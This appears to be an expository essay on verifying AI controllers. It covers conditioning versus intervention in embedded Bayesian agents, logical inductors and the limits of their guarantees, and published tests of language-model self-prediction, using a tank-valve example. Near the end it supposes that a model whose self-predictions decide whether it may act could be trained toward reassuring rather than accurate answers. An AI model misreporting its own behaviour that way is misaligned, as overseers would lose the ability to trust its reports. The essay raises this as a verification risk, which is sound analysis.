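An embedded Bayesian agent conditions on its own action, which gives $c = 0.9$ and $d = 0.1$. Cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2, so the agent cooperates. Its choice is evidence about which universe it is in, though the choice doesn't cause the twin's.

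Intervening gives the opposite answer, because it sets the agent's action without changing the probabilities of the universes. Each universe must give the other action a tiny probability, so that it predicts what would follow from it. Under the intervention, the twin cooperates with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does, so cooperating is worth 1 and defecting is worth 2. Meulemans and colleagues chose conditioning partly because it can lead agents to cooperate. They also argue that it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions.

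A verifier often needs to predict what happens when one component is changed on its own. Suppose the two valves that must both open run the same program, and their shared model has learned that whenever one opens, so does the other. The model correctly predicts that the tank is safe given that valve 1 opens. But if an engineer forces valve 1 open for a test, its opening is no longer evidence that valve 2 will open, and the tank spills if valve 2 stays shut. The conditional prediction also misses the risk of updating only one of the valves.

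The verifier could compute the intervention from the same mixture by not updating the weights on the action, but it would need access to the individual universes and their weights, which a network that outputs only $\rho(e \mid h, a)$ doesn't provide. The two calculations agree if the agent's beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent. Meulemans and colleagues measure the dependence by mutual information, the average amount that learning one reveals about the other. It is zero exactly when the beliefs are independent, and about 0.53 bits in the example above. They also prove that it is always positive for the universal prior that favours simple universes, because a universe with two similar agents is simpler to describe than one with two different agents. The agents' predictions under this prior, which makes them so general, are therefore unsuitable as statements about interventions.

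### Beliefs as market prices

These Bayesian agents are uncertain about which theory is true but know what each theory implies. A real controller may have a program's full text and still not know what the program will do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses this kind of uncertainty.

A logical inductor assigns mathematical sentences prices between 0 and 1 each day, and these prices serve as probabilities. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. A theorem prover keeps publishing new theorems. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out and whose orders vary continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means not ruled out by the theorems published so far. The prices form a logical inductor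 if no such trader can exploit them.

To find the day's prices, the algorithm combines the traders into one large trader, with a limit on how much each can lose. It then looks for prices at which the combined trader can't profit, however the unsettled sentences turn out. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The proof uses a map that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, keeping every price between 0 and 1. This map is continuous, so it has a fixed point. At that point, the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, and neither trade can make money. The algorithm approximates this point more closely each day.

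This also handles diagonal sentences. For each day $n$, one such sentence is "the price of this sentence on day $n$ is below one half". If the price were clearly below one half, the sentence would be true and worth buying. If it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and worth selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these sentences converge to one half.

They also prove a form of self-trust. Roughly, if $P_n$ is the price on day $n$ and $f(n)$ is a later day, then

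$$P_n\bigl(\varphi \;\big|\; P_{f(n)}(\varphi) > p\bigr) \;\gtrsim\; p.$$

Conditional on later giving $\varphi$ a probability above $p$, the inductor already gives $\varphi$ a probability of at least about $p$. A prover limited by the Löbian obstacle can't prove the equivalent claim about its own proofs. The inductor avoids the obstacle because its claim concerns probabilities, uses a slightly gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, and allows an error that vanishes only as $n$ grows.

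That last concession makes the result much less useful for a certificate. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after its prices are changed on any finite number of days. We could therefore set the price of "this valve program never spills the tank" to 1 for the first million days, whatever the program does, and every theorem about the inductor would still hold. If the tank is due for demolition in 50 years, the theorems imply nothing about any price its operators will ever see. A bound for a particular date would need a separate argument about how fast the prices of the relevant sentences improve.

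### How well language models predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues consider embedded Bayesian agents an idealised version of AI systems built on large pretrained models, which also predict actions and observations together. Language models can predict some of their own behaviour, but their accuracy in published tests is far below what a proof would need.

In *Looking Inward*, a 2025 conference paper, Binder, Chua and colleagues tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained a model to predict what it would do in a hypothetical case, such as what the second character of its answer would be. They then trained a second model to predict the first, using the same records of the first model's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8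 percent of the time. This suggests that Llama used information about itself that wasn't in the records. The method worked on simple tasks but failed on more complex ones.

Other results are less favourable. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song, Hu and Mahowald asked 21 open models without such training about sentences, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than a nearly identical model's answers did. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. These models are all older than the leading systems of late 2026, which may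 do better.

Even a much higher test score wouldn't establish a contract, because the score is an average over chosen questions and the valve contract has to hold in every state. A model that correctly predicts 99.9 percent of its outflows may be wrong mainly at level 9, where errors matter most. The prediction and the action also come from the same network, so one fault could affect both. And if the prediction decides whether the model may act, training could favour reassuring answers over accurate ones.

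Self-prediction can still help a verifier look for failures. Engineers can query the model for states at level 7 or above in which it would release less than 2 units, then run it in those states. Each run shows whether the predicted violation is real, so a wrong prediction only wastes some testing time. If the model predicts no such states, the engineers still have to prove the contract or enforce it with a guard.
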